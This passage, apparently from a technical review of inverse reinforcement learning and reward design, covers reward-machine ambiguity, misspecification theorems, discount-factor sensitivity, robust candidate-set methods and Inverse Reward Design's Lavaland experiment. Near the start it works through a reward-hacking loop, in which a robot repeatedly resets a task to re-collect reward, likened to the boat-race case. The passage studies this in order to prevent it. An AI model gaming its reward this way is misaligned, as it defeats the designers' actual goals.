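With sequences of up to 8 labels, the smallest machine that fitted had only three nodes, because it used one node for both success and the trap. When the researchers allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 solutions fitted. They conclude that recovering a unique machine of the true size would require longer sequences. Longer sequences could rule out some of these solutions, but they can't separate success from the trap, because the demonstrator acts identically in both.

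The smaller machine can still account for the demonstrator avoiding the trap, because it can give different rewards for the two ways into the shared node. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for success and 0.2 for the trap. A machine that gives 100 for entering through the second arrangement, 0.2 for entering through the bad one and 0 afterwards leads to the same behaviour as the true machine.

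Shehab and colleagues did not test the merged machine in a different environment, but its effect there can be worked out. Suppose a new workshop has a button that clears the table and returns the machine to its first node, and a fresh attempt takes ten steps. After success, the robot should leave the button alone, because waiting is worth 100 and starting again is worth only 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90. In the trap, it should press the button, because waiting is worth nothing. With the merged machine, the robot can't tell success from the trap, so it must act the same way in both.

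If the machine gives its 100 on entry and nothing afterwards, the robot presses the button every time, clearing the table so that it can succeed again and collect another 100. Under the true reward it earns 1 every ten steps, for a total of about 10.5 instead of 100. The result is the same kind of loop as in the boat race, even though the demonstrations were perfect and the inferred machine fitted them exactly.

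The danger is greater if a designer keeps only the diagram and writes new rewards for it. A reward of 1 for reaching the last node would make the trap as valuable as success, and the robot would head for whichever was nearer.

A learner given recorded demonstrations may not discover the trap. After 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the same task, two machines still fit the data, not counting renumbered copies, and a million demonstrations did not rule out either one. In one of them, the bad arrangement has no effect once the robot has made the first arrangement. To rule that machine out, the learner would need to see the demonstrator pass through the bad arrangement, return to the first one and act at random there. Such a record is rare because a competent demonstrator avoids the bad arrangement, and one that has entered it wanders aimlessly. In the later method of Shehab and colleagues,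 the learner chooses a path and asks how the demonstrator would act after it, so it could ask about this case directly.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Real demonstrators also behave differently from the learner's model of them. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which differences matter when the learner has unlimited data. They consider two standards, requiring the learned reward either to have the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

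By the weaker standard, the softmax model recovers the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator tries every action sometimes and chooses the best actions most often, whatever pattern the mistakes otherwise follow. By the stricter standard, the only harmless error is a wrong value for α, which measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this error is harmless in a closely related model, where a wrong level of randomness only rescales the reward. If the demonstrator is half as consistent as the learner assumes, all the inferred rewards come out half as large, which doesn't change how they rank policies.

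However, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator isn't robust to any departure from that assumption, even by the weaker standard.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The learner also has to assume a discount factor, and small errors in it can matter a great deal. Suppose a courier in a lobby can go straight to the office for a reward of 1, or go through the kitchen, which takes two steps and earns nothing. The courier's discount factor is 0.95, but the learner assumes 0.9.

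The learner might infer a reward that adds a penalty of 36 for entering the kitchen and a bonus of 40 for going from there to the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, the kitchen route is worth

−36 + 0.9 × 40 = 0,

exactly as under the true reward, so the demonstrations can't rule this reward out. With the courier's own discount factor, it is worth

−36 + 0.95 × 40 = 2,

which is more than the 1 for going straight. An agent that optimises the learned reward with a discount factor of 0.95 will therefore go through the kitchen, which the courier was trying to avoid. If the courier's discount factor were 0.91, a penalty of 180 and a bonus of 200 would have the same effect. A smaller error in the discount factor only requires larger numbers.

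Skalse and Abate (2024) show, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would give one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. Almost any two rewards are about that far apart, so in the worst case the learned reward ranks policies no better than an arbitrary one.

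The rewards a learner can tell apart also depend on the transition probabilities it assumes. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right and ends up going straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as rewards of −1, 5 and −1 for the three outcomes in that order, so both lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor the robot always goes straight right, and it earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. A learner that wrongly believes the floor is slippery can't distinguish the two rewards.

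Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. A person who hardly cares which of two things happens will choose almost at random, so a tiny error in the measured frequencies can reverse the apparent preference. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the softmax model, two rewards with opposite rankings can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because potential-based terms can make the rewards larger without changing the behaviour.

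These theorems describe worst cases. A learner that prefers simple rewards would choose a single reward of 1 over a penalty of 36 and a bonus of 40. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of the problems, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward.

The theorems also cover only Markov rewards. If the learner already knows the nodes of a reward machine, the reward is Markov in the product MDP, but it depends only on the node and the labels, so the theorems don't automatically apply. The discount problem still arises. Adding γ·Φ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for every transition from node u to node u′ gives another reward machine with the same nodes. This machine leads to the same behaviour under the assumed discount γ, but it can rank policies differently under the true discount. The theorems don't cover a learner that also has to find the nodes.

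### Better models of people

A more accurate model of the demonstrator would help, but the learner can't infer one from the demonstrations alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer a person's reward and their way of pursuing it at the same time. The learner has to assume a model of behaviour or, as *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes, learn one from a separate set of demonstrations by people who behave in the same way.

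The demonstrator may also have known something the record leaves out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens in healthcare, where a sensible decision can look like a mistake if the data omit what the clinician saw. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. In the coffee task, such a change might suggest that the robot's operator had seen a wet floor.

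Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, without modelling how demonstrators make mistakes. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's loss under it is within their limit. The method keeps the whole set of feasible rewards, which it describes with linear inequalities.

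If the limits are correct, extra demonstrators can shrink this set but never remove the true reward from it. Kim and colleagues prove that when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy, that policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. They also prove that this can hold even if all the demonstrators are poor, provided that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit.

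The researchers tested the second guarantee on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward. This shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For maximum-entropy IRL it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats frequent behaviour as good, and most demonstrators ignored most of the portals.

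The limits are hard to know in practice. If a designer sets one too low, it can exclude the true reward, and if all are too high, they exclude very little. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits. Their set also always contains the useless reward that gives the same amount for everything, so they need a further rule, which is to pick the reward that separates the demonstrators as clearly as possible from a policy known to be bad. The method covers only Markov rewards and still requires a discount factor.

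### Demonstrations in several environments

Another remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a reward ambiguous, because the runs possible there may not reveal every important difference between candidate rewards. Some environments reveal more than others. In one of the paper's examples, a reward learned in the first environment also works in the second, but one learned in the second can fail in the first.

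The workshop with the button would be a revealing environment for the block-stacking robot. The demonstrator would press the button in the trap but not after success, so the learner would have to give the two situations separate nodes. But the demonstrator would have to start some runs in the trap, and a designer who doesn't suspect the ambiguity has no reason to arrange that. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose the environments, which could reduce the need to guess which ones are revealing.

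Demonstrations at a single discount factor can't reveal potentials that depend only on the machine's nodes, however many environments they come from, because these potentials cancel in every environment with that discount factor. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Markov reward can be determined exactly if the learner knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, "always wait" is such a policy if the designer knows that waiting always gives zero reward.

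### Keeping every candidate and acting cautiously

The agent can keep every candidate reward that fits the demonstrations and choose a plan that does tolerably well under each. After a million block-stacking demonstrations, the learner still couldn't tell whether the bad arrangement was a trap or had no effect. A cautious robot would avoid it. If the arrangement was harmless, the robot would lose only the few steps it took to go around.

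This works only if at least one candidate reflects the danger, so it would not help the robot with the button if every candidate failed to distinguish success from the trap. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead selects a reward at the centre of the feasible set. That gives the agent a definite objective, but the agent can't learn from a single reward where the candidates disagree.

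Caution can also protect against errors in a hand-written reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards that are all sufficiently correlated with the true one. The designer has to decide how strong that correlation must be.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the set of candidates from the written reward itself. Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works there. The paper's method therefore uses the reward as evidence about what they want in those situations and leaves open what they want in others.

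The method describes a run by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward by a list of weights. Let w be the true weights and v the weights the designer writes. Let φ(v) be the average features of a robot that optimises v in the training environment. The designer is assumed to write v with probability

P(v | w) = exp(β·w·φ(v)) / Z(w),

where w·φ(v) is the true return of that robot, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then combines this with a prior to give the probability of each candidate for the true reward.

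Suppose the designer of a coffee robot can write a reward that penalises broken vases or one that ignores them, and writes the second. A delivery is worth 1, or 0.9 if the robot has to walk around a vase. The designer may be indifferent to vases, or may think that a broken vase cancels the value of the delivery.

If the training environment had no vases, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour. The designer was then equally likely to write either one, whatever they thought of vases, so the robot keeps its prior. If a vase stood on the shortest route and β = 5, an indifferent designer would leave out the penalty about 62% of the time, since exp(5)/(exp(5) + exp(4.5)) ≈ 0.62. A designer who cares about vases would leave it out about 1% of the time, since exp(0)/(exp(0) + exp(4.5)) ≈ 0.01. The omission is therefore about 57 times as likely if the designer is indifferent.

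Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not apply the method to history-dependent rewards, but their reasoning also applies to the faulty formula "eventually coffee and eventually office". A designer who tested it only from the usual starting square, where the error has no visible effect, could have meant either this formula or the correct one. The two formulas lead to different behaviour from (4,5). A robot that plans for the worse case delivers the coffee from there, because a proper delivery satisfies both.

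### Lavaland

The experiment used a grid called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly and should prefer dirt to grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. The robot sampled candidate rewards from its posterior and chose the route whose worst-case reward was highest. The researchers counted how often it stepped on lava.

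In the simplest test, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In another test, the readings from two sensors had always matched during training, but now one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could go to the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified as the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided these problems in the simple tests.

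The harder tests had no lava indicator, and both robots received 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target, because it could label lava as the target.

Evaluating a worst case also requires a reference point. If the robot assigns zero reward to its starting position, it will tend to stay there whenever it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by assigning zero reward to the average run in the training environment, so that the robot aimed for behavior similar to what had worked before. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

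The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would walk around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it walks around lava, so the paper suggests that the robot ask the designer about cases where its candidate rewards disagree. The method also requires knowledge of the environment the designer had in mind and a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Exact inference would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers used approximations. One treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training and then runs ordinary IRL. They tested the method on simulated designers, not on people.

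Later work mainly changes what the designer writes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the written rewards can come from a different family than the candidates for the true reward, so a designer could write a simple reward even if the true one is complicated. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot looks for a true reward that explains them all. Each written reward has to work in only one environment. For example, the designer of the coffee robot could write one reward for runs that start at (4,6) and another for runs that start at (4,5).

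The method combines these rewards by assuming that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. But a designer who misreads "until" is likely to misread it every time, so the method could count a repeated mistake as strong evidence of what the designer wants.
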